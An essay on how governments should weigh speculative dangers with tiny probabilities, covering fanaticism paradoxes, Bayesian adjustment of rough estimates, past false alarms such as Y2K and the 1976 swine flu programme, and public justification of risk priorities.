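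Small risks also add up across people. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air above a crowd. If the bullet is certain to hit one of 20,000 people, each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being hit, which is below Buffon's threshold. If we ignore each person's risk for that reason and then add the risks up, the total is zero, even though someone will certainly be hit. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) conclude in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a threshold either leads people to ignore risks they should not ignore, including a person's certain death, or is impossible for ordinary people to use.

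Kosonen also imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a great many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator treats that chance as zero, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, even if firing all the systems would almost certainly have worked. The operators could instead ask what they can achieve together, but then whether any one of them should fire depends on how many others there are.

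A better rule, called tail discounting, avoids the division problem. We arrange the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends, where the total probability is below the threshold. We then count ten equally deadly variants of an epidemic together, with a combined probability of four in a million. But Kosonen shows that a trader can get people who follow this rule to pay for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind either still lets some tiny probabilities dominate or leads to circular preferences.

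Thresholds still save time. An office that receives thousands of warnings can set aside the least likely ones without studying each, as long as it first groups warnings with similar effects. But the probability threshold should fall as the possible harm rises, which makes the rule a rough expected-value calculation.

### Fifty thousand good deals

Every way of dealing with tiny probabilities seems to have a serious drawback. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He keeps making such offers, each time multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

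| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 50% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰’⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but someone who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such chances must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, it is right to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. Under a timid theory, it is right to refuse one of the trades however large the new prize is. Under a non-transitive theory, every ticket is better than the one before it, but the last is not better than the first.

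Expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, because it ranks even the smallest chance of an infinite reward above any certain finite reward. Barrett thinks this would leave people constantly looking for tiny differences in the chance of infinite value, with little time for practical concerns such as dams or wheat.

Thresholds are timid, and so is the view that value has an upper limit. To show what timidity implies, Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the raffle is changed so that, if it succeeds, it saves 10,000 lives in 99 percent of cases and 999 in the other 1 percent. This is clearly an improvement. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, and so on. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves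 nobody. On a timid theory, this may be no better than the original raffle. If so, at least one of the changes was not an improvement, even though it would save ten times as many lives in 99 percent of the successful cases and only one fewer in the rest.

A limit on value also makes the worth of an action depend, strangely, on distant events. If wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the universe might already be close to the limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would then be worth almost nothing.

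Non-transitive preferences can form a cycle. A person who prefers ticket A to ticket B, B to C, and C to A will pay a small fee each time to swap for the ticket they prefer, and after three swaps will have the original ticket and less money.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life from malaria, or on research that has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. He admits that choosing the research at a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ seems wrong to him too, but he thinks rejecting fanaticism is worse. A person who rejects it must refuse trades like the devil's, and must also either rank lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or treat minute differences in probability as decisive. Their choices would also have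 to depend on events nobody can now affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

Wilkinson gives evidence that intuitions about probability are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. This evidence weakens the intuition against the research, but it may also weaken the case for the devil's trades. Someone who treats a 1 percent risk as zero will probably also ignore the 0.1 percent lost in each trade, and so overrate all 50,000 trades.

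Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who are unsure which theory is right will still choose recklessly if they handle that uncertainty with expected value and give recklessness any credence at all. According to a forum summary of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney suggests a middle way, in which a person's preferences can be incomplete, so rationality neither requires nor forbids taking the tiny chance.

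Recent work examines whether real choices depend on such tiny probabilities. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad grants that efforts to protect the far future may have a chance of success well above Monton's threshold. But he warns that the chance can fall below it once the case for these efforts also depends on several radical claims about the future and ethics.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, discusses the idea that value has an upper limit as a reply to fanaticism. It describes a future in which 100 billion people live happily and in freedom at any one time. Intuitively, a guarantee of this future should not be given up for a gamble with a 99.9 percent risk of extinction, however good the alternative future might be. The essay treats this intuition as support for a limit, but does not accept that a limit would justify working only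 on preventing extinction and similar catastrophes.

This dispute matters much less for the three invented dangers. Even the low estimate for the laboratory escape is 1 in 10 million, about 500 trillion times the chance that the devil's last ticket works. Someone can refuse that ticket and still pay for safer laboratories.

### Shrinking weak estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) that people shouldn't treat a rough estimate as the expected value. For example, a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not as good as one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

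The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this by giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66, which work as a prior. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores about 3.97, and one with a hundred scores about 4.88.

For estimates without reviews to count, Karnofsky uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, as the prior. Its standard deviation measures its spread, and about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the mean. The estimate's standard error measures in the same way how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth. The adjusted value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation or standard error.

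Suppose that measures against dangers save on average 1 life per £1 million, with a standard deviation of 1. A speculative measure has an estimate of 100 and a standard error of 100. The prior mean has a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/10,000, so the adjusted value is

(1 × 1 + 100 × 0.0001) ÷ (1 + 0.0001) ≈ 1.01

A better-understood measure has an estimate of 3 and a standard error of 1. The weights are equal, so the adjusted value is (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2. This is about twice the other measure's adjusted value, even though the other measure's original estimate was over thirty times higher.

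Karnofsky also uses this adjustment to answer the mugger. If the prior mean is 0 and an offer has an estimated value of *X* with a standard error of *X*, its adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). That is about 0.1 for an offer of 10 and about 0.001 for an offer of 1,000, so exaggerating lowers the offer's adjusted value. Karnofsky thinks it is far too weak a precaution to assume, as people often do, that an estimate has a 99.99 percent chance of being worthless, because 0.01 percent of *X* still grows without limit as *X* grows.

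The result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. In a bell curve, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* argues that nobody has grounds for such confidence, and that a prior this extreme would have led to false predictions in the past. The campaign that eradicated smallpox, for example, did far more good than an ordinary health programme. Toby Ord, a philosopher who commented on Karnofsky's post, agreed that people should adjust rough estimates but denied that a bell curve, even one on a logarithmic scale, fits the mugger's case.

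A prior with a heavier tail gives extreme values more probability. Suppose that 99 percent of measures follow the bell curve above and 1 percent are exceptional, saving 100 lives per £1 million. Despite its large error, the estimate of 100 is about 1.6 times as likely for an exceptional measure as for an ordinary one, so it raises the chance that the speculative measure is exceptional from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. The measure's adjusted value becomes about 2.6. The better-understood measure stays at 2, because its estimate is precise enough to rule out a value of 100. Adding a 1 percent chance of exceptional measures to the prior is therefore enough to put the speculative measure ahead.

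Shrinking an estimate therefore helps only as far as the prior is reliable. For a charity that treats children for worms, Karnofsky asks whether the prior should come from other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general, and he doesn't know the average for any of them. He relies partly on intuition, which he admits can be an excuse for believing what one wants. If the people who made the estimate had already lowered it because it looked too good to be true, lowering it again would wrongly count the prior twice.

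Some correction is still necessary, because ranking favours overestimates. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the top option usually disappoints even if the estimates are right on average, since an option is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high. Suppose ten measures are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average, or about 2.5 too high with a hundred measures. A long list of speculative dangers is therefore likely to have an exaggerated one at the top.

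### Acting on a weak ranking

When a danger is cheap to study, a government can fund research before it funds protection. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the laboratory escape has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a 99 percent chance that it can't happen. Its overall probability is still 1 in 100,000, so protecting against it saves an expected 2.5 lives per £1 million. Suppose also that the government has £20 million and that each measure saves lives at a constant rate. Without further information, the government should spend everything on the wheat disease and save an expected 80 lives.

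Now suppose a £1 million study would reveal whether the escape is possible. If it is, the government can spend the remaining £19 million on the laboratory and save 4,750 lives. If not, it can spend the money on the wheat disease and save 76. The expected total is 0.01 × 4,750 + 0.99 × 76, or about 123 lives, so the study is well worth its cost. It would be worth paying up to about £7.6 million for it.

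Karnofsky complained that the usual calculations give no reason to investigate. The example suggests that the fault is in leaving the study off the list of options, not in expected value itself. But the example assumes that the study gives the right answer, that it does so before the danger arrives, and that the government will act on it. An inconclusive study may only delay protection.

The value of a measure that helps against several dangers depends less on any one probability. Suppose a £10 million emergency food reserve would save an expected 15 lives from the wheat disease and 25 from an epidemic that interrupts supplies. That is 4 lives per £1 million, the same as for the measure against the wheat disease alone. If the epidemic turned out to be impossible, the reserve would still save an expected 15 lives. This approach assumes that the dangers threaten the same weak point and that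 protecting it does not make something else worse.

A government can also look for dangers that are neglected, meaning few people are working on them, and tractable, meaning extra work would make a difference. The first inspector at a laboratory will probably find more faults than the twentieth. But the earliest work isn't always the most useful, since half a flood barrier protects nobody. A danger may also be neglected because people looked into it and found nothing.

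The ranking should also count the harm each measure does. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, a world government would eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but its authoritarian rule would make the whole future 5 percent less valuable. Someone who ranked options only by extinction risk would choose the world government, even though it would leave 95 percent of the future's value, compared with an expected 99 percent without it.

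Finally, a government can divide its budget in case its estimates are wrong. If the estimates are right and each measure saves lives at a constant rate, dividing the budget saves fewer lives than spending it all on the best measure. Spending £10 million each on the wheat disease and the dam would save 50 lives in expectation, whereas spending all £20 million on the wheat disease would save 80. But if the probability of the wheat disease is at the low end of its range, the divided budget would save 14 lives and the concentrated one only 8.

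## What past false alarms and ignored warnings show

A government that doubts its own risk estimates may look at how earlier warnings turned out. If most were groundless, it should probably lower its estimate for the next one.

People often make this argument from a single case. They say people once feared that coffee would ruin society, but it turned out to be fine, so some present danger is probably fine too. According to the blogger algon33, the computer scientist Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to fears about coffee in this way.

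In 2024 Alexander tried and failed to find a version of this argument that worked. He compared it to arguing that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a kind of fish too. Like the story of Rutherford and Szilard, the argument relies on a single case, which cannot show how often people are wrong.

Alexander thinks the coffee story might be meant to remind people of many other scares, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But people can just as easily recall dangers that hardly anybody worried about in time, such as tobacco and lead in petrol. Anyone who uses past scares as a rule of thumb has to show that people worry needlessly more often than they overlook real dangers. Alexander doubts that anyone has shown this, or perhaps that anyone could.

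How the speaker found the example also matters. Suppose a list of 100 past warnings contains either 20 false alarms or 80, and we think these are equally likely. Someone who searches the list for a false alarm will find one either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the example is not evidence for either number. If they drew one warning at random and it was a false alarm, the ratio would be 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, and our credence that the list contains 80 false alarms should rise from 50 to 80 percent.

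In the October 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 argues that many of the warnings people laugh at came true. Critics of coffee houses feared they would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Socrates warned that books would weaken people's memories, and few people now recite epic poems by heart.

The essay contains no measurements, though its claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read difficult books needs them. It also concedes that the forecasters got many details wrong and that most of these changes did more good than harm. But its examples show that whether we judge a warning to be right depends on which version of it we assess. Someone who warned that coffee houses would breed rebels and destroy society would have been right about the rebels but wrong about society.

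A long list of failed predictions is harder to answer than one false alarm. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor reviews a century of predictions that technology would soon destroy civilisation. After the First World War, writers and politicians expected the next war to do it, and the British politician Stanley Baldwin blamed aircraft in particular. Later generations feared that radioactive fallout would kill all life, that overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s, or that industry would run out of metals.

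Landau-Taylor finds the same pattern each time. Specialists describe an extreme event that is possible in principle. Some then publish vivid scenarios in which it happens within a decade or two, and journalists and film-makers leave out the caveats. After twenty or thirty years without a catastrophe, most people lose interest. He accepts that the pattern does not refute any particular prediction, and that civilisation is surely closer to destroying itself than it was in 1918.

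His cases also failed in different ways. The war Baldwin feared did come, and bombers flattened cities, but it killed about 7 percent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. Predictions about what a nuclear war would do to the climate are largely untested, because no such war has happened. Smog and acid rain declined after rich countries made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s. A warning that leads people to remove a danger can look like a false alarm afterwards.

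### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of cases in which governments had ignored early warnings. Its editors had also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions, but received none they thought suitable. The best attempt to count such precautions began with that failed request.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched for such cases themselves in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner described the results for the Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013).

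They counted a case as a false positive only if a government had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave scientists at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took this phrase from a scale that climate scientists use, where it means 67 to 95 percent.

The researchers looked for possible false alarms by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged cases, most of which came from four publications. They checked each case against international scientific reviews, or against national reviews and journal articles when no international review existed.

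| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No government took measures | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had looked at only one of several harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

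All four false positives happened in the United States. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate everyone against swine flu. In 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats, apparently through a mechanism that is not relevant to people. It was slow to let companies use radiation to kill germs in food. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture arranged for extra maize to be planted because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to ruin much of the harvest. The blight returned but did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

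Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, and that fear of false positives should not stop governments from taking precautions, but their count is too weak to support this.

One reason is that scientists can rarely be confident that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. If all 32 unresolved cases turned out to be harmless, the list would contain 36 false alarms, or 41 percent instead of 5 percent.

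Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the researchers called risks real on weak grounds, treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as established causes. A nonexistent risk could count as real by these criteria. He thinks this may explain why they found so few false positives.

The definition also excludes scares on which no government acted, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. This exclusion makes sense for a study of regulation, but the argument that people have worried before applies to all warnings, including those that governments were right to ignore. If the 11 unregulated scares were groundless too, as many as 47 out of 88 warnings (53 percent) could have been false alarms.

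A more basic problem is that somebody had already called each of the 88 cases needless, so they are not a sample of warnings in general. The count is better evidence of how often critics of regulation are right than of how often warnings are wrong. Even if Cox is correct about some of the 28 real risks, the list shows that people sometimes call true warnings false alarms.

The evidence on ignored warnings has a similar fault. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee finds that only five of the 34 case studies in the agency's two volumes describe precautionary action. In several others, including asbestos and lead in petrol, decades passed between the first warnings and effective measures. Senior public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but the industry had a virtual monopoly on research into it until the 1970s. These cases show that ignoring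 a warning can do great harm. But the editors chose them for what they could teach about early warnings, so we can't use them to estimate how often governments act too late.

Nearly all the cases in both collections also concern chemicals, food, medicine or pollution. Scientists can feed saccharin to rats, or compare the health of people who do and don't use mobile phones. Such tests are often impossible for speculative dangers, so the error rate for warnings about them could be quite different.

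### The Y2K bug

When a disaster doesn't come after a huge effort to prevent it, people sometimes can't agree on whether the effort prevented it. The best-known case is the Y2K bug, which Pinker treats as a panic. Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. People feared that banks, power stations and lifts would fail when 2000 began. Companies and governments spent as much as $500 billion on repairs and checks, and almost nothing went wrong.

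The new year would have been quiet if the repairs worked, but also if there had never been much to repair. To tell these explanations apart, we can look at places that made few repairs. If the repairs prevented a disaster, those places should have had far more trouble.

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin, who had been sceptical of the danger beforehand, compares those who prepared for Y2K with those who started late or did not prepare. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to avoid the country for five weeks around the new year, yet Italy had no serious failures. Small businesses and schools that had not prepared also reopened in January with few or no problems. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted. He thinks organisations should have repaired the few systems that could not be allowed to stop,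 and fixed the others only if they failed.

Defenders of the repairs have several replies. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) suggests that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere.

Umpleby (2017), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, gives a better explanation. Multinational companies had been helping Italian utilities with repairs, apparently without telling the government. When the country's Y2K coordinator began calling the utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Countries that started late could also learn from those that had started early which equipment was vulnerable, and replace only that. The control systems that caused the most concern, which are common in power grids and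 pipelines, were made by only six to eight manufacturers. Umpleby also grants that fewer of the chips embedded in machines were vulnerable than people had feared.

Quiggin replies that if countries could borrow each other's results so easily, they cannot have needed to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He adds that, in that case, Australia could have waited and borrowed the results too. Umpleby's explanation works well for power stations but does not account for schools and small businesses, which had their own computers and had often done nothing to prepare them.

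The Y2K bug was real. An audit of 100,000 British PCs in 1998 found that a quarter could not handle the change of date. A consultant who led Deloitte's work on the problem recalls in the Gulf Times that computers that controlled factories also had faults. Over 70 percent of American companies said in surveys before the new year that they had already had Y2K glitches, yet the public had heard about almost none of them. Faults were common but usually easy to fix after they appeared.

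Quiggin thinks people could have worked this out during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year. The Gartner Group, a consultancy, had predicted that 35 percent of failures would happen that year. There were no reports of failures in critical systems, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

That was a little too confident. By the rule of three, a year without failures is compatible with an expected number of up to 3. If 35 percent of the failures were due in 1999 and 65 percent in 2000, the upper limit for 2000 is 3 × 65/35, or about 6. Six failures would not end civilisation, but one could be at a nuclear power station. In the spring of 1999, the systems that monitored reactors in Russia and Ukraine were not ready for the new date, and foreign engineers helped repair the essential equipment. The comparison with Italian schools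 cannot show what would have happened without those repairs.

Quiggin attributes the overspending mainly to how organisations assign blame. A manager who decided to wait for failures would get little credit if all went well and might be sued if it did not. Ordering a complete check was safe, because people would take a quiet new year as proof that it had worked. The size of a response is therefore poor evidence of how serious the danger was.

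### What false alarms cost

Responding to an alarm can be the right decision even if it turns out to be false. The householder with the water sensor can pay a plumber £150 to prevent £6,000 of damage, so calling the plumber is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 40 is due to a leak. When responding costs more, people should accept fewer false alarms.

The swine flu programme of 1976 was an expensive response to a serious warning. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu strain, and one died. The strain resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and experts believed that every new strain so far had led to a major epidemic. In March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

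About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme. The vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves, in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 people vaccinated. The pandemic never came. Hansen and Tickner report direct costs of over $124 million, and lawsuits probably added another $100 million.

The flu pandemic of 1968 killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme was worth its cost in money alone as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 12 percent. Given what experts believed in March, Ford's decision to prepare was reasonable.

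But he could have prepared without vaccinating everybody at once. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. According to the minutes, the adviser's committee never properly discussed this. Some members apparently rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long. This was a fair worry, since doctors in the 1957 pandemic had used only about a quarter of the doses when massive outbreaks began. Still, British researchers soon found evidence that the danger was smaller. They gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four became ill, with minor symptoms. The government could have stopped on this evidence before anyone had the vaccine.

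Mazur, a sociologist who studied old health scares, points out that acting on a false warning can also make regulators less credible when they next issue a warning.

The response can also do far more harm than a vaccine, as in Pinker's two military examples. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. But the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning this, so belief in the "missile gap" was probably not the only reason for the arms race.

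The other example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Beforehand, President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof of Iraqi nuclear weapons, because it might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". This argument left out the dangers of invading. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people, and nobody found a nuclear weapons programme. United Nations inspectors had searched Iraq for more than three months before the invasion and found no evidence of one. Inspection did far less harm than war and was producing the right answer, so Iraq is a poor argument against investigating uncertain dangers.

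### Which past warnings count as similar

Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a different count of past warnings, by Allan Mazur. He took 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, which another researcher had collected in the 1970s. The cases were old enough for scientists to have had time to settle them. He judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

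His list is a better guide to warnings in general than the 88 cases, because nobody chose its warnings for being false. But it includes only warnings that became public controversies. Landau-Taylor gives another rate in Palladium. He describes about eight ways, leaving out AI, in which people expected technology to destroy civilisation, and none of them has.

| Past cases | False alarms | Share |
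|---|---|---|
| Allegedly needless regulation, by Hansen and Tickner's definition | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| The same list, if every unresolved case and unregulated scare was groundless | 47 of 88 | 53% |
| Public controversies over the health risks of technology, 1948–1971 | 13 of 31 | 42% |
| Predictions that technology would soon destroy civilisation | 8 of 8 | 100% |

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. A new danger can be grouped with past cases in many ways, and the groups have different frequencies. A warning about an engineered virus, for example, is a health warning, a prediction of catastrophe and a claim about laboratory safety. The cases in a narrow group are more alike, but there are often too few of them to give a reliable frequency. Broadening the group adds cases, but many of them have little in common with the new one.

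Eight failed predictions are too few to show much. By Laplace's rule, the next would still have a 1 in 10 chance of coming true. Pinker's own list of failed prophets also includes psychics, televangelists and founders of religions. Landau-Taylor leaves out Christian movements that expected the Last Judgment, because they foresaw a permanent utopia and did not expect technology to bring it about. Adding 192 religious prophecies to his eight would lower the next prediction's chance to 1 in 202 under the same rule, although we would have learned nothing about the danger itself.

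We can do better by grouping warnings by features known to be more common among true ones. *Resources* reports that, in Mazur's cases, warnings were true more often if they first appeared in ordinary research from a recognised scientific institution than if they came from a government agency or a campaign group. They were also more likely to be true if they appeared alone than if the news was already full of other health scares. Heavy publicity made no difference. But dividing 31 cases leaves few in each group, and there are important exceptions. Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, was not working at a scientific institution, and her book came out soon after several other scares.

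A reference class gives only a prior, which evidence about the particular danger should then change. Suppose a laboratory test suggests that a new food additive is harmful, with a likelihood ratio of 18, the same as for the water sensor. Someone who starts from Mazur's 18 valid warnings to 13 false ones should put the probability that the additive is harmful at about 96 percent, while someone who starts from 1 in 100 should put it at only 15 percent. If further tests raised the combined likelihood ratio to 10,000, both should be at least 99 percent sure. For many speculative dangers there are no such tests, so the choice of past cases can determine the conclusion.

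## Whether those who set priorities owe the public a justification

If the choice of past cases can determine how serious a danger looks, whoever chooses the cases has a lot of influence over what a country prepares for, and other people may reasonably ask for an explanation. The third objection to imagined dangers is that the people who worry about a particular danger have not justified putting it first.

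Someone can fail to justify a priority even if the danger is serious. Suppose an engineer warns a council that a bridge may collapse, but can't explain why repairing it should come before fixing the school roof. The engineer has failed to justify a ranking, but the bridge is just as likely to collapse. Many warnings can be justified without a full ranking. To justify a £20,000 inspection, the engineer only has to show that it is a better use of the money than whatever the council would otherwise buy, which is much easier than showing that the bridge is the greatest danger in the county.

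### A worrier, a donor and a government

Someone who lies awake worrying about asteroids needs reasons for the worry only because everyone's beliefs should fit the evidence. A friend can point out that the worry is out of proportion. But the worry takes nothing from anyone else, so the person does not owe the public an explanation.

A donor who pays for asteroid research is spending private money, and could spend it on paintings instead. But large donors also affect other people, because in many countries their gifts lower their taxes, and the research they fund can change what governments do. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2021), a critique of research on human extinction by two scholars in that field, describes how few people fund it. By December 2021 one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and $196 million for work on potential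 risks from AI. By then the field's ideas had also appeared in a report by the United Nations Secretary-General, and a think tank was passing advice from the field's scholars to the British government.

A donor with enough influence to set priorities should publish what it funds and why. But it should not need the public's approval, because private money can support research into dangers that most people wrongly dismiss.

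A government owes the public the most justification, because people can't opt out of its taxes and bans. In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) repeat the argument that a man may reasonably play Russian roulette with his own head if he thinks the risk is worth taking, but not with the head of someone who hasn't agreed, however small the chance of a bullet. Hansson's visitor to the arms factory was endangering only himself, whereas a government nearly always decides for others. If it allows a risky laboratory, the neighbours bear the danger, and if it closes the laboratory, patients may lose a treatment. Neither group has agreed to this, so consent alone can't settle which policy is right, but its absence explains why both groups can demand reasons.

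The public can also lose much more than money. Cremer and Kemp discuss a 2019 paper in which Bostrom asks how civilisation could survive if an invention let almost anyone cause mass destruction. He describes one possibility, making everybody wear a tag with cameras and microphones, which officials would monitor. Bostrom was considering a hypothetical world, but Cremer and Kemp object that he drew policy recommendations from it. A foundation that paid for research on this idea would owe the public some explanation, but far less than a government that issued the tags would.

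### Public reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* defines public reason as the requirement that the rules of common life be justifiable, in some sense, to everyone they apply to. Its supporters often argue that people are free and equal, and that nobody is naturally under anyone else's authority, so a person who wants to make rules for others has to give them reasons they could accept.

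The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) that judges, officials and candidates for office should be ready to defend fundamental decisions with reasons that citizens of different religions and philosophies could reasonably accept. He exempted universities, churches and private associations. By this standard, the minister owes the public such reasons for fundamental decisions, but the donor and the person who worries about asteroids do not.

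*On Actualizing Public Reason* notes that Rawls's rule concerns only constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. Most spending on flood barriers is neither, so applying the rule to it extends the rule. Emergency powers are closer to what Rawls had in mind. Cremer and Kemp warn that fear of extinction could be a perfect excuse for such powers. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more people died where governments had used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

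Public reason can rule out one argument for acting on a danger and leave others available. Some researchers calculate that the future could contain 10⁵⁸ happy simulated minds, and conclude that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than saving a billion people now. This relies on total utilitarianism, the view that we should make the sum of well-being as large as possible, including by adding happy people. Many reasonable citizens reject that view. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted even consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. A minister defending laboratory inspections could not expect taxpayers to accept the researchers' argument, but could point instead to the people an epidemic would kill.

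In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls also wanted citizens to rely on science only where it is uncontroversial. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude almost every speculative danger, because scientists disagree about how likely such dangers are. But citizens who dispute a conclusion can still agree that officials reached it fairly, and a theory from medicine builds on that possibility.

### Accountability for reasonableness

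No health service can pay for every treatment, and reasonable people disagree about which patients should come first. Some want to help the sickest, while others want to produce the most health overall. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, explains that some countries set up national commissions to agree on principles, but that the results were too general and unclear to settle real cases. With the psychiatrist James Sabin, he proposed agreeing on a fair procedure instead. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, give four conditions:

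1. Decision-makers publish the grounds for their decisions.
2. They rely on reasons that the people affected can agree are relevant.
3. They can revise a decision in response to new evidence and arguments.
4. Somebody enforces the first three conditions.

The procedure is meant to make decisions legitimate, which is different from making them right. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares this to a fair trial, after which people can accept a not-guilty verdict even if they disagree with it. Similarly, residents of a town that loses its flood barrier to a vaccine programme might accept the decision if they had seen the reasons and had a chance to answer them.

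The theory has influenced the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which new drugs the British health service must pay for. But a published list of relevant reasons may not settle much. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, objects that almost any consideration is relevant to getting value for money in health. NICE has weighed cost-effectiveness against the severity of a disease, the needs of children, innovation and other factors. Without a rule for weighing them, officials have to rely on intuitions they can't fully explain, so drug companies and other lobbies can influence the outcome without anyone noticing.

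Lobbies could try to influence how dangers are ranked, since firms that build flood barriers gain if floods rank first. Publishing the weight given to each danger would make this influence harder to hide. If a ministry spent £2 million per life saved on floods but only £200,000 on epidemics, people could see the difference and ask why.

The third condition is harder to meet for disasters than for drugs. A patient who is refused a treatment knows it and can appeal. Nobody knows in advance who would die in a future epidemic, and those who die can't appeal afterwards, so scientists, campaigners and members of parliament would have to challenge the decision for them before the epidemic starts.

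### Who should judge the dangers

Cremer and Kemp want to go further and give the public a direct say, by having assemblies of ordinary citizens deliberate on policies to reduce extreme risks before governments adopt them. They say humanity's survival is everyone's project, so anyone who wants to exclude some people's views needs a compelling argument. They also think that diverse groups reason better than narrow ones, and that voters are unlikely to approve extreme measures, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a slightly better chance of a glorious future.

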